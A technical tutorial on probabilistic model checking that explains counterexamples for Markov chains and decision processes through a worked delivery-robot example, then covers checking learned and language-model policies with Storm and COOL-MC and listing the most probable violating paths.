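# Counterexamples in probabilistic model checking: verifying, diagnosing and repairing policies

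## Policies, Markov models and what counts as a counterexample

Probabilistic model checking is a technique for verifying systems that behave partly at random. An engineer describes the system as a model with states and transition probabilities, and specifies a requirement, for instance that the probability of ever crashing is at most 0.1. A program called a model checker then computes the probability of crashing in the model and compares it with the bound. If the probability is too high, another algorithm can extract a counterexample, which is a set of runs that end in a crash and whose combined probability exceeds the bound.

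Engineers have applied probabilistic model checking to randomised algorithms, security protocols and communication networks, among other things. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey of its applications, also describes a growing interest in controllers, where the engineer specifies the desired behaviour in a formal logic and the software constructs a decision rule that meets it. The technique can also check an existing decision rule, whether a programmer wrote it or a learning algorithm produced it.

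### Models with choices and models without

The usual model for such decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, one of them initial, and a finite set of actions. Each state allows some of the actions, and each allowed action leads to next states with given probabilities. Labels mark the states that matter for the requirement, such as those in which something has gone wrong. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, uses a children's board game as its example. The probabilities come from the die, and the player chooses which fruit to pick when it shows a basket. A reduced version has 90 states and the full game has around 22,500.

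An MDP leaves open which action to take in each state, and a policy is a rule for making that choice. Verification researchers also call a policy a scheduler, strategy or adversary. In general, the choice can depend on the whole history of the run and can be made at random. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, and a deterministic policy does not randomize.

A policy resolves the choice of action in an MDP, leaving the induced Markov chain, in which each state has a single distribution over next states. For a memoryless deterministic policy, the chain has the same states as the MDP. A policy with memory may act differently on two visits to the same state, so the MDP's states are not enough. Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models*, handle that case by making every finite history a separate state.

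### The delivery robot

The following example and its numbers are invented, and it is small enough to work through by hand. A delivery robot starts in s0 and can take a short or a long route. The short route leads to a narrow passage, s1, or to an open hall, s2. The long route always leads to the hall.

| State | Action | Next states and probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| s0, start | short | s1 0.5, s2 0.5 |
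| s0, start | long | s2 1 |
| s1, narrow passage | fast | goal 0.6, crash 0.2, s0 0.2 |
| s1, narrow passage | slow | goal 0.75, crash 0.05, s0 0.2 |
| s2, open hall | direct | goal 0.95, crash 0.05 |
| s2, open hall | careful | goal 0.97, crash 0.03 |

A robot that enters the goal or crash state stays there. The policy under examination uses the actions short in s0, fast in s1 and direct in s2. The requirement is a crash probability of at most 0.1.

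Model checkers need such a requirement in a formal language, usually probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). A PCTL formula attaches a probability bound to a statement about how a run unfolds. The basic statement, "Φ until Ψ", means that the run reaches a state with property Ψ and every earlier state has property Φ. If Φ is true of every state, this reduces to "eventually Ψ". A safety requirement generally has the form P≤λ(eventually bad), where λ is the threshold, so the robot's requirement is P≤0.1(eventually crash). PCTL can also express deadlines, such as "a crash within two steps".

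For a Markov chain, the requirement holds if the probability of reaching a bad state from the initial state is at most λ. For an MDP, the standard reading requires this bound to hold under every policy.

Let p(s) be the probability that the robot, starting from state s, eventually crashes. Clearly p(crash) = 1, and p(goal) = 0 because the robot never leaves the goal. In every other state the value is the average of the values of the next states, weighted by the transition probabilities:

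p(s0) = 0.5 · p(s1) + 0.5 · p(s2)

p(s1) = 0.2 + 0.2 · p(s0)

p(s2) = 0.05

Substituting the second and third lines into the first gives p(s0) = 0.1 + 0.1 · p(s0) + 0.025. Then 0.9 · p(s0) = 0.125, so p(s0) = 5/36, or about 0.139, and the policy violates the requirement.

The same method works for any finite chain. Bad states get the value 1, states that cannot reach a bad state get 0, and every other state gets the weighted average of its successors' values. Ábrahám and colleagues note that the resulting system of linear equations has exactly one solution. Uniqueness depends on the rule about zeros, which is easy to overlook. Without it, the goal state would contribute only the equation p(goal) = p(goal), which every number satisfies.

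To check the MDP under all policies at once, the model checker takes the largest of the weighted averages over the allowed actions in each state. Some memoryless deterministic policy always attains the maximum, even though there are infinitely many policies and each may use its whole history. For the robot, the maximum is again 5/36, because short, fast and direct are the riskiest choices in their states. A robot that takes the long route and then goes direct crashes with probability only 0.05, well within the bound. The MDP therefore fails the requirement even though some of its policies meet it.

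### Why one bad run is not enough

The number 5/36 measures how bad the policy is, but we have to look at runs to see how the crashes happen.

In ordinary, non-probabilistic model checking, a counterexample can be a single run. If the requirement were "the robot never crashes", the run that goes from s0 to s1 and then crashes would refute it. An engineer can replay that run step by step to look for the mistake, which is a large part of why people use model checkers. Jansen (2015), in *Counterexamples in Probabilistic Verification*, quotes Edmund Clarke, one of the founders of the field: "It is impossible to overestimate the importance of the counterexample feature."

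The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities along it, so the same run has probability 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1. The bound allows a crash probability of exactly 0.1, so this run alone does not refute the requirement. The safe policy (long, then direct) also has a crashing run, with probability 0.05. The existence of a crashing run is therefore not enough to show that a policy breaks the requirement, which depends on the total probability of all its crashing runs.

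Hartmanns and Modderman (2026) explain in *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* that an ordinary verdict typically comes with one path through the model, whereas a violated probability bound may need a set of paths whose total probability exceeds the bound. Sometimes a single path is enough. If the robot's threshold were 0.05, the run through the passage would be a counterexample by itself. If the threshold were 0, any crashing path would be one, because the bound would again mean "never crash".

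Path probabilities can be added only if no run is counted twice. For example, one path might be s0, s1, crash, and another might be the same path with one more step in the crash state. Every run that follows the longer path also follows the shorter one, so adding their probabilities would inflate the total. Ending each path at its first bad state prevents this. No path is then the beginning of another, so the paths are mutually exclusive, and the probability of eventually reaching a bad state is the sum of the probabilities of all such paths.

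For the robot the sum is easy to write down. In the first round, before any return to s0, it can crash in the passage (0.1) or in the hall (0.5 · 0.05 = 0.025). It goes back to s0 through the passage with probability 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1, and then faces the same two dangers again. The total is therefore

0.125 + 0.125 · 0.1 + 0.125 · 0.1² + … = 0.125 / 0.9 = 5/36,

the value that the equations gave. In general the sum has infinitely many terms, and someone has to show that it converges. Hartmanns and Modderman did so with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs down to the last inference, and report that the convergence arguments cost them more time than any other part of their proofs.

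### Violating paths, counterexamples and their size

The definitions in use today go back to Han, Katoen and Damman, in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, which appeared in 2009. Given a Markov chain that violates P≤λ(eventually bad):

- A violating path is a finite path from the initial state that ends in a bad state and meets no bad state earlier. The papers call it an evidence.
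- A counterexample is a set of violating paths whose total probability is greater than λ.
- A counterexample is minimal if no other counterexample has fewer paths.
- A counterexample is smallest if it is minimal and no other minimal counterexample has a greater total probability.

Ábrahám and colleagues let a violating path continue beyond its first bad state. They leave a continuation out of the sum if the set already contains the shorter path, so the totals are the same.

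The robot illustrates all four terms. Its violating paths, in order of probability, begin like this:

| Violating path | Probability |
|---|---|
| s0, s1, crash | 0.1 |
| s0, s2, crash | 0.025 |
| s0, s1, s0, s1, crash | 0.01 |
| s0, s1, s0, s2, crash | 0.0025 |

No single path has a probability above 0.1, although the first has exactly 0.1. The first two paths have a total probability of 0.125, so they form a counterexample. So does the first path combined with the third, with a total of 0.11, or with any other violating path, however improbable. All of these pairs are minimal, but only the pair with 0.125 is smallest.

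Every counterexample for the robot must contain the path s0, s1, crash, because the infinitely many other crashing paths have a total probability of only 5/36 − 0.1, about 0.039, which is too little to exceed the threshold. Whatever else is wrong with the policy, the violation therefore depends on the robot driving fast through the narrow passage on its first attempt. Not every model has such an indispensable path. In a small chain that Han and colleagues use as an illustration, the threshold is 0.5 and the most probable violating paths have probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.09. At least three paths are needed to exceed the threshold, and the first three form the smallest counterexample, with a total probability of 0.55. Replacing the third path with the fourth gives 0.52. This counterexample is still minimal, because it also has three paths, but it is not the smallest, because its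 total probability is lower.

The smallest counterexample is preferred because fewer paths are easier to read, and a larger margin over the threshold makes the violation clearer. A set of paths can be a counterexample without either property. Adding more violating paths to a counterexample always yields another counterexample, and the largest counterexample is the set of all violating paths.

A counterexample for an MDP consists of a policy and a counterexample for the Markov chain that the policy induces. Unlike in a single Markov chain, a set of paths is not enough, because the paths have probabilities only once a policy has fixed the actions. Also, two paths that need different actions in the same state cannot both belong to one memoryless deterministic policy. For the robot, the counterexample consists of the policy (short, fast, direct) and, for example, the two paths with total probability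 0.125. Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum (2008), in *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking*, point out that one can always choose the policy with the greatest probability of reaching a bad state, because that policy breaks the bound if any policy does.

If a bound of the form "at most λ" is violated, there is always a finite counterexample. Han and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose the probabilities of infinitely many violating paths add up to some number L greater than λ. The partial sums converge to L, so they exceed λ after finitely many paths, and those paths are a counterexample. The proof fails for strict bounds. If the robot's crash probability had to be less than 5/36, the policy would also violate that requirement, because its crash probability is exactly 5/36. But the first two paths have a total probability of 0.125, the first four 0.1375 and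 the first six 0.13875. No finite number of them reaches 0.13888…, so a counterexample must include the whole infinite set.

### Requirements with a lower bound

Some requirements set a minimum probability for a desired outcome, for instance that the robot reach the goal with probability at least 0.9. The robot's policy also fails this requirement, because the same kind of equations give a probability of 31/36, about 0.861, of reaching the goal.

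Every run either reaches the goal or never does, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The requirement "reach the goal with probability at least 0.9" therefore means that the probability of never reaching the goal must be at most 0.1, and it fails exactly when that probability exceeds 0.1. A counterexample is a set of runs that never reach the goal and have a total probability above 0.1. Collecting paths that reach the goal and showing that their total probability is below 0.9 would prove nothing, because any sufficiently small collection has a total below 0.9. As Andrés and colleagues remark, even the empty set would pass this test.

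The negation of "eventually the goal" is "never the goal", which is easy to confuse with "eventually some state other than the goal". The robot satisfies that last condition immediately, with probability 1, when it is in s0. In one line, the survey by Ábrahám and colleagues gives this condition where the argument needs "never the goal", so a reader who programs the formula as printed will get nonsense.

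A finite path that has not yet reached the goal might still do so later, so it does not by itself show that a run never will. Han and colleagues therefore look for parts of the chain that have no exit and contain no goal state. (A part without exits, in which every state is reachable from every other, is called a bottom strongly connected component.) A run that enters such a part can no longer reach the goal, so a finite path into it is proof enough. The lower bound on reaching the goal becomes an upper bound on reaching these parts, and all the definitions above apply unchanged.

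In the robot's chain, the crash state is the only dead end. A run that moves between s0 and s1 forever would also miss the goal, but the probability of n such rounds is 0.1 to the power n, which tends to 0. The probability of never reaching the goal is therefore the probability of crashing, 5/36, and the two crashing paths with total probability 0.125 refute the lower bound on reaching the goal as well as the upper bound on crashing. This depends on the model. If the robot could also run out of battery in the passage and stop there, those runs would add to the probability of missing the goal but not to the probability of crashing, and the counterexamples to the two requirements could differ.

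Deadlines change the construction slightly. For the property "reach the goal within h steps with probability at least 0.9", a path that has taken h steps without reaching the goal is a failure, even if it has not entered a dead end.

Lower bounds on safety are the easy case, because a run violates safety by reaching a bad state, which a finite path can show. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026), which deals with MDPs whose policy only partially observes the state, uses the requirement that the probability of never entering a bad state is at least α. Its counterexamples are sets of finite paths into bad states with total probability above 1 − α. With α = 0.9, this requirement is the same as the robot's crash requirement.

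### A separate computation, and a late one

Model checkers could compute probabilities long before they could produce counterexamples to probabilistic properties. *Counterexamples for Timed Probabilistic Reachability* (Aljazzar, Hermanns and Leue, 2005) was the first paper on probabilistic counterexamples, and it dealt with continuous-time Markov chains. Aljazzar and colleagues explained that they took up the problem because the inability to provide counterexamples was limiting the use of model checking for such chains. Three years later, Andrés and colleagues observed that the subject had begun to attract attention only recently, some fifteen years after the first studies of probabilistic model checking. In 2009, Han and colleagues still described counterexample generation in this setting as almost undeveloped.

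The delay is partly due to how the two kinds of checker work. An ordinary model checker explores the model, and for simple requirements like "never crash" it already has the path to a bad state when it reaches one. Jansen describes such counterexamples as arising on the fly. A probabilistic checker solves equations to get one number per state, which for the robot are 5/36 for s0, 41/180 for s1 and 1/20 for s2. This calculation doesn't produce any paths. At the time of their survey, Ábrahám and colleagues knew of no algorithm that produced probabilistic counterexamples during the check. All the methods they describe start after the checker has found the violation, and either search for individual paths or extract a small part of the model that is enough by itself to violate the requirement.

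Hartmanns and Modderman see the relation a little differently. They argue that the checker does compute a counterexample, if only implicitly, because the number it returns is the total probability of all violating paths. The set of all these paths is a valid counterexample but useless as an explanation, and finding a much smaller one inside it takes extra work. On either view, diagnosis takes work beyond checking. In the Storm workflow that Volk and colleagues describe, it is a third step, after building and checking the model, and they warn that it can add significant overhead.

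## Building and checking the Markov chain that a policy induces

The first two steps of that workflow, building and checking, determine whether there is a violation to diagnose. To check one policy, an engineer can start at the initial state and add only the states that the policy can reach. This usually takes less computation than building the whole MDP and then deleting every action that the policy does not take.

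Either way, the environment has to exist as a program first. Storm reads the language of PRISM, another probabilistic model checker, and in that language the delivery robot looks like this:

```
mdp
module robot
  s : [0..4] init 0;   // 3 = goal, 4 = crash
  [short]   s=0  -> 0.5:(s'=1) + 0.5:(s'=2);
  [long]    s=0  -> 1:(s'=2);
  [fast]    s=1  -> 0.6:(s'=3) + 0.2:(s'=4) + 0.2:(s'=0);
  [slow]    s=1  -> 0.75:(s'=3) + 0.05:(s'=4) + 0.2:(s'=0);
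  [direct]  s=2  -> 0.95:(s'=3) + 0.05:(s'=4);
  [careful] s=2  -> 0.97:(s'=3) + 0.03:(s'=4);
  [end]     s>=3 -> 1:(s'=s);
endmodule
label "crash" = s=4;
```

Each line with an arrow is a command. The word in square brackets names the action, and the condition before the arrow, called the guard, determines the states in which the action is available. The possible next states and their probabilities follow the arrow. The last line defines the label "crash" as a condition on the variables. The robot's program is no shorter than the table of its actions, but in a larger model, a single command with the guard "fuel > 0" can cover thousands of states.

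### Following the policy through the model

Given the program and a policy, the construction goes as follows.

1. Put the initial state on a list of states to process.
2. Take a state from the list and attach its labels. If the requirement is already decided there, for instance because the robot has crashed, add no successors.
3. Otherwise query the policy once for its action in this state.
4. Look up that action in the program, enter its transitions in the chain, and put every successor that is new on the list.
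5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list is empty.
6. Search backwards from the bad states. Every state that this search misses has probability 0 and drops out of the equations.
7. Solve the equations for the remaining states.

With the policy (short, fast, direct), the construction reaches all five of the robot's states. The backward search from the crash state finds s2, s1 and s0 but not the goal, which leaves the three equations that gave 5/36. If the policy takes the long route instead, s0 leads only to s2, which leads to the goal or the crash state. The construction never reaches s1, so it never queries the policy there, and even a reckless choice of action in the passage would leave the computed probability at 0.05. That result is correct for a robot that starts in s0, but it guarantees nothing for a robot switched on in the passage.

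How much smaller the chain is than the MDP depends on both the environment and the policy. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, compared the two for policies from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. In one model, a taxi must deliver passengers without running out of fuel. Its MDP has 8,576 states and 39,608 transitions, while the chain has 252 states and 507 transitions. In another, an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. The MDP has 1,077,628 states and the chain still has 1,000,000, which is the number of ways to place three objects on 100 cells. The obstacles move at random and can reach every cell, so the policy rules out almost no states. It does cut the transitions from 119 million to 29 million, and Storm could check the chain although it ran out of memory on the full MDP. On a grid of 12 by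 12 cells the check failed even for the chain, and models of that size need methods that do not enumerate states.

### How COOL-MC connects a network to Storm

COOL-MC, the tool that Gross and colleagues built for these experiments, is a Python program on top of Storm. As Storm explores the model, it calls a COOL-MC function for each new state. The function passes the values of the state's variables to the neural network and returns the network's action, and Storm expands only that action. COOL-MC evaluates the network without analysing its weights, so the method does not depend on the number of layers or neurons. The number of states matters because each state needs a query. In the collision model on the 10 by 10 grid, building the chain took 3,106 seconds and checking it took 226 seconds.

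A network normally has one output for every action, including those that the guard forbids in the current state. According to *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), COOL-MC takes the action with the largest output, or the first available action in alphabetical order if that one is unavailable.

The verdict therefore applies to the network together with this rule. Suppose that the robot's network gives its largest output in s0 to the action slow, which exists only in the passage. The available actions are long and short, so the rule picks long, which comes first in the alphabet. If the robot then takes direct in the hall, it crashes with probability 0.05 and the policy passes the check. If the programmer had named the short route "brief", the rule would have picked that route instead. The same network, driving fast in the passage, would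 then crash with probability 5/36 and fail. A real robot may handle an unavailable action in another way, for example by standing still. A report of a verified probability should also state how many states needed a substitute action.

### Policies that randomise

Many learned policies do not fix one action per state but draw one at random. The chain then needs the average of the actions' distributions, weighted by the probabilities with which the policy chooses them:

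P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that a leads from s to s′. Suppose the robot takes the short route with probability 0.55 and the long one with 0.45, and otherwise drives fast and direct. It goes from s0 to s1 with probability 0.55 · 0.5 = 0.275 and to s2 with probability 0.725. The equations give a crash probability of about 0.097, so the policy just meets the requirement.

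A check that keeps only the most probable action in each state can give the wrong verdict. Here it would keep the short route, compute 5/36 and reject a policy that is within the bound. It can also accept a policy that violates the bound. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compared this kind of check with the full mixture and with a check of the whole MDP, using simplified versions of two Atari games (Freeway and Crazy Climber) and an obstacle-avoidance task.

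| Model and event | Likeliest action only | Full mixture | Whole MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, crossing the road | 123 states, 0.7, 2.5 s | 496 states, 0.7, 11 s | 496 states, 1.0, 0.06 s |
| Crazy Climber, collision | 8,192 states, 0.0, 146 s | 40,960 states, 1.0, 1,313 s | 40,960 states, 1.0, 0.4 s |
| Avoidance, collision within 100 steps | 625 states, 0.84, 1.5 s | 15,625 states, 0.84, 1,325 s | 15,625 states, 1.0, 2.0 s |

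In Crazy Climber, the shortcut gives a collision probability of 0, but the policy actually collides with probability 1. Checking the whole MDP gives the maximum probability over all policies. If some policy always crosses the road, that maximum is 1, even if the policy being checked crosses 70% of the time.

Gross and Spieker write that the whole MDP has more states and transitions than their chain. In their figures, the MDP has 1.4 to 1.7 times as many transitions but the same number of states. This is expected when the network gives every action at least a tiny probability, because every state reachable in the MDP is then also reachable in the chain. For such policies, building the chain hardly saves memory and takes a great deal of time, but it gives the probability for the policy in question. Checking the whole MDP first can still be useful when it fits into memory, because if even the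 worst policy stays within the bound, there is no need to query the network.

### Policies that remember

If a policy's memory is finite, each state of the chain can be a pair (s, m) of an MDP state and a memory state, instead of a full history. The pair determines the action, the environment supplies the next state s′, and the policy's update rule supplies the next memory state m′. The result is again an ordinary Markov chain, whose size is at most the number of MDP states times the number of memory states.

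A robot might try the short route once and, if it ends up back at the start, take the long one from then on. This policy needs one bit of memory, with m = 0 before the first return and m = 1 after it. From (s0, 1) the robot crashes with probability 0.05. From (s1, 0) the probability is 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.05 = 0.21, and from (s0, 0) it is 0.5 · 0.21 + 0.5 · 0.05 = 0.13. The robot switches to the long route too late to meet the requirement. The hall now appears twice in the chain, as (s2, 0) and (s2, 1), but (s1, 1) never appears because the robot does not enter the passage again after returning to the start.

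COOL-MC supports only memoryless policies. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, recommends that the modeller apply the same construction by adding the relevant history to the state as extra variables, which increases the number of states and transitions.

### Solving the equations

Storm has a mode that solves the linear equations in exact fractions, eliminating the variables one after another. Arithmetic with unlimited precision is slow and suits only relatively small models (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019, *Optimistic Value Iteration*).

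The standard algorithm for larger chains is value iteration. It gives bad states the value 1 and all others 0, then repeatedly replaces each value with the weighted average of the successors' values. After n rounds, the value of a state is the probability of reaching a bad state within n steps. For s0, the successive values are 0, 0.125, 0.125, 0.1375, 0.1375 and 0.13875, which are the partial sums of the path probabilities given earlier.

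In general, the values approach the true probability without reaching it, so the program needs a rule for when to stop. The usual rule is to stop once no value changes by more than a small tolerance in a round, and in 2019 most model checkers used a default tolerance of 10⁻⁶. *Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value Iteration* (2023) calls this rule "formally unsound". The values can change very little in a round and still be far from the true probability.

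In an invented extreme case, a robot waits at a crossing. In every step it crashes with probability 10⁻⁷, gets across safely with the same probability, and otherwise keeps waiting. By symmetry, it eventually crashes with probability 0.5. Value iteration raises the value from 0 to 10⁻⁷ in the first round and stops, because the change is smaller than the tolerance. If the tolerance applies to the relative change instead, the program runs for about 900,000 rounds and stops at roughly 0.083. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot passes the check under both versions of the rule, even though its true crash probability is 0.5. In a milder example from Hartmanns and Kaminski, the tolerance is 0.05 and the program stops at 0.42, while the true value is 0.5. They grant that the usual rule happens to give a good answer on most case studies, but the error has also turned up in benchmarks and in models from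 real applications.

Apart from rounding errors, value iteration from zero can only underestimate the crash probability. If it reports a value above λ, the violation is real and the search for a counterexample can begin. If it reports a value at or below λ, the true probability may still be higher than λ, so ruling out a violation also requires an upper bound on that probability.

Interval iteration gets the upper bound from a second run of the same computation that starts from 1 instead of 0. For the robot, with the goal fixed at 0, this run gives s0 the value 0.225 after two rounds and 0.13975 after six. Combined with the lower bound from the first run, this puts the true probability between 0.13875 and 0.13975. The backward search in step 6 comes before the numerical work because, if the goal were not fixed at 0, it would keep its starting value of 1 and the upper values would never converge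 to the true probability. Computing the maximum over all policies of an MDP takes a further step. A policy might circle forever in a group of states that it could leave, so the program has to merge each such group into one state. An induced chain doesn't need this step because it has no choices left.

Two later methods try to get the upper bound with less computation. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) derives it during the computation and takes larger steps. Hartmanns and Kaminski run ordinary value iteration, guess an upper bound slightly above the result, and test the guess with further rounds. If the guessed values fall, the guess was a true upper bound; if they rise, it was not, and the program continues with a smaller tolerance. In their example, the first guess of 0.47 failed because the next round raised it to 0.476. A later guess of 0.524 fell to 0.519. The lower value was then 0.479,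 and the true value of 0.5 lay between the two.

Ordinary use of Storm leaves some numerical error, which matters when a result is very close to the threshold. In his work on weight-space programming, Gross set each threshold 10⁻⁴ below the optimum when testing whether policies were optimal, so that such errors could not make an optimal policy fail the check.

### Sepsis treatment and bridge maintenance

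Two studies from 2026 apply the whole procedure to larger problems. In the first, on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, Gross used a public benchmark that other researchers derived from about 17,000 intensive-care records. It has 716 clinical states, each representing a cluster of similar patients, and an artificial initial state that distributes patients as in the admission data. Each of the 25 actions combines one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. The second study, *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), models the upkeep of three bridges over 20 years. The state records the year, the remaining budget and the condition of each bridge on a scale from 0 to 9. Each year, the policy chooses between doing nothing, minor repairs, major repairs and replacement for each bridge.

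| | Sepsis treatment | Bridge maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Full MDP | 717 states, 112,821 transitions | 156,579 states, 50,915,203 transitions |
| Induced chain | 717 states, 35,045 transitions | 27,856 states, 227,468 transitions |
| Event | the patient survives | a bridge fails |
| Probability under the policy | 0.8751 | 0.0355 |
| Best possible probability | 0.8751 | 0 |

The sepsis policy achieves the highest survival probability possible in this model, while the worst policy would give 0.633. This result is unsurprising because Gross trained the network to imitate an optimal policy computed by Storm, then replaced every suboptimal action during further training. The chain has as many states as the MDP, so here too the policy removes transitions but no states.

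The more interesting questions go beyond survival. In the PRISM program a patient's condition is a number, so COOL-MC attaches labels by looking up 47 clinical measurements for each state. One label marks the quarter of states with the highest organ-failure scores. Under any policy, at most 46.67% of patients survive without passing through such a state. Gross also found that the fluid dose of the previous four hours was the network's most important input in 93.4% of the states. He suspects that the network has learned to continue earlier dosing instead of responding to the patient's condition, which the survival probability alone would not have revealed.

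The bridge policy meets Gross's example requirement of a failure probability of at most 0.05, but it is not optimal, because another policy in the full model avoids failure altogether. The size of the policy's chain depends on the property being checked. The probability that some bridge falls into poor condition is 0.3616, and the chain for this property has only 5,174 states because exploration stops at the first poor bridge, before any later failures.

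Under COOL-MC's rule for unavailable actions, a network that chose repairs beyond the budget would in effect skip maintenance for the year, because the alphabetically first combination of actions is to do nothing on all three bridges. Gross reports that no state of the chain is labelled with this combination. If his labels record the action that was finally executed, COOL-MC never applied the rule.

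Gross also changed the network's input to always indicate one of the last four years, which raised the failure probability to 0.0754. The policy had evidently learned to spend less on repairs near the end, because a collapse after year 20 doesn't reduce its reward. He invented most of the deterioration rates, so these probabilities describe the model and not any real bridge.

### Language models as policies

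A large language model can replace the network if states are translated into text and the model's replies into actions. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) added this translation to COOL-MC in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. For each state, a template produces a prompt with the rules of the task and the current values, and a parser looks for the name of an action in the model's reply. If it finds none, it can use a default action. Fixed random seeds ensure that the same prompt always yields the same reply. The policy was made deterministic in this way because a randomized policy would require the model's output probabilities, which the software running the models did not provide.

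The experiments covered five small open models, with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On Frozen Lake, a slippery 4 by 4 grid with holes in the ice, four of them fell into the water with probabilities between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy from reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral 7B, never fell in. Its chain has four states and ten transitions, which is exactly what results from answering "up" in every cell of the top row. Such an agent slides back and forth along the edge and never reaches the goal. This behavior satisfies a safety requirement, so a requirement for progress is needed as well. In the taxi task, the smallest model never ran out of fuel, but two of its replies in a chain of six states contained no valid action, and the default action may partly explain why it never ran out.

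These models were modest even in 2025, and we can infer little from their probabilities about the large models of late 2026. The method's slowness is a more lasting problem, since every state requires a full reply. One small reasoning model took more than four hours to produce a chain of 17 states.

In Gross's weight-space programming, the language model writes the weights of a small neural network once, and that network serves as the policy. He tried this with two recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on three tasks including Frozen Lake. In all 18 runs the network reached the best possible probability. The same experiments show that the share of correct actions is a poor predictor of the verdict. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states but met its safety requirement with probability 0, because a single wrong action is fatal if it occurs in a state that every run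 passes through. Other networks were optimal in only 39% of states and still reached the best possible probability, because their mistakes did not affect the requirement from the initial state.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) treats a different problem, in which the Markov chain represents a language model's text output and there is no environment for actions to affect. Its probabilities are about what the model writes, rather than what happens to something in an environment, such as the taxi in the taxi task.

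### Common errors

Most mistakes in this procedure do not produce an error message. They produce a probability, and often a plausible one.

- The label for bad states may match no state. If the robot's program had the label "crash" on s=5, the crash probability would be 0 under every policy. To catch this, count the labelled states, or compute the maximum over all policies in a small version of the model. A maximum of 0 is a warning sign.
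- The features may be in the wrong order. A network receives a bare list of numbers, and if the PRISM program lists the fuel level where the training environment had a coordinate, the network will still return an action. Typical signs are many unavailable actions and a verified result much worse than the results in training. COOL-MC does not assume any formal relation between the training environment and the PRISM program, so the user has to compare the two on sample states.
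- The policy may have a hidden memory. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one query to the next, and a chat program may keep earlier replies in its prompt. During construction the queries follow the order in which the program explores the model, which need not be the order of any real run. The result is a chain that belongs to no policy. Building it twice, with a different order of exploration, will often give two different probabilities.
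- The requirement may end too early. Of six networks that Gross's language models wrote for a taxi with two jobs, all completed both jobs with certainty, but two of them never completed a third. The two-job requirement could not reveal this, because exploration stops once it is decided.

Simulating the policy in the training environment can reveal several of these errors at once. If the policy (short, fast, direct) crashes with probability 5/36, then 10,000 simulated runs should contain about 1,389 crashes, give or take 70. A count of 900 would mean that the simulator and the chain differ in their model of the policy or the environment. The test cannot find an error that both share, such as a wrong crash probability for the narrow passage.

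## Listing the most probable violating paths

The most direct way to get a counterexample is to list violating paths from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds λ. For the robot, this order is easy to find by hand. A chain with thousands of states needs a search algorithm, and Han and colleagues showed that the algorithms for finding shortest routes on a map can be used.

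### From probabilities to distances

Route planners add distances, but the probability of a path is the product of its transition probabilities. The following method uses logarithms to turn this product into a sum.

1. Add a new state t, and replace all transitions out of bad states with a single transition to t of probability 1. Every violating path now leads to t, and none continues past its first bad state to another.
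2. Give each transition from s to s′ the length −log P(s, s′), where P(s, s′) is its probability.
3. Find the shortest path from the initial state to t, then the second shortest, and so on.
4. Add up the probabilities of these paths and stop as soon as the total exceeds λ.

The length of a path is the sum of its transitions' lengths, which equals −log of the path's probability, so more probable paths are shorter. Probabilities are at most 1, so no length is negative, and Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths, applies without changes.

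With natural logarithms, the robot's two transitions out of s0 each have length 0.693. The transitions from the passage back to the start and to a crash each have length 1.609, and the transition from the hall to a crash has length 2.996. The shortest path to a crash through the passage therefore has length 2.303 (−log 0.1), and the shortest through the hall has length 3.689 (−log 0.025). Each return to the start adds 2.303 to a path's length, which multiplies its probability by 0.1.

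| Rank | Returns to s0 | Place of the crash | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | passage | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | hall | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1 | passage | 0.01 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 1 | hall | 0.0025 | 0.1375 |
| 5 | 2 | passage | 0.001 | 0.1385 |
| 6 | 2 | hall | 0.00025 | 0.13875 |
| 7 | 3 | passage | 0.0001 | 0.13885 |

The search stops after two paths for λ = 0.1 but needs seven for λ = 0.1388, because the total probability of the first six is 0.00005 too low. If the requirement is "strictly below 5/36", the search never stops.

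The resulting list is always a smallest counterexample. If it stops at k paths, the k − 1 most probable paths do not exceed λ in total, so no other k − 1 paths do either, and the list is minimal. It is also smallest because no other set of k paths has a greater total. Han and colleagues prove this by exchange. If a smallest counterexample left out a path more probable than one of its members, swapping the two would give a set of the same size with a greater total, a contradiction. For the robot, such a swap turns the pair with probabilities 0.1 and 0.01 into the pair with 0.1 and 0.025.

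### Algorithms that can stop at any number of paths

Many k-shortest-paths algorithms require k in advance. Here k is unknown until the paths' total probability exceeds λ, so the search has to produce one path at a time and be able to continue after each.

Eppstein's 1998 algorithm can list the k most probable violating paths, and in 2009 it had the best known bound on running time. For a chain with n states and m transitions, its running time grows as m + n log n + k. The recursive enumeration algorithm of Jiménez and Marzal has a worse bound, m + k · n · log(m/n), but Han and colleagues report that it is faster in practice. Both running times depend on k, which can be exponential in the number of states.

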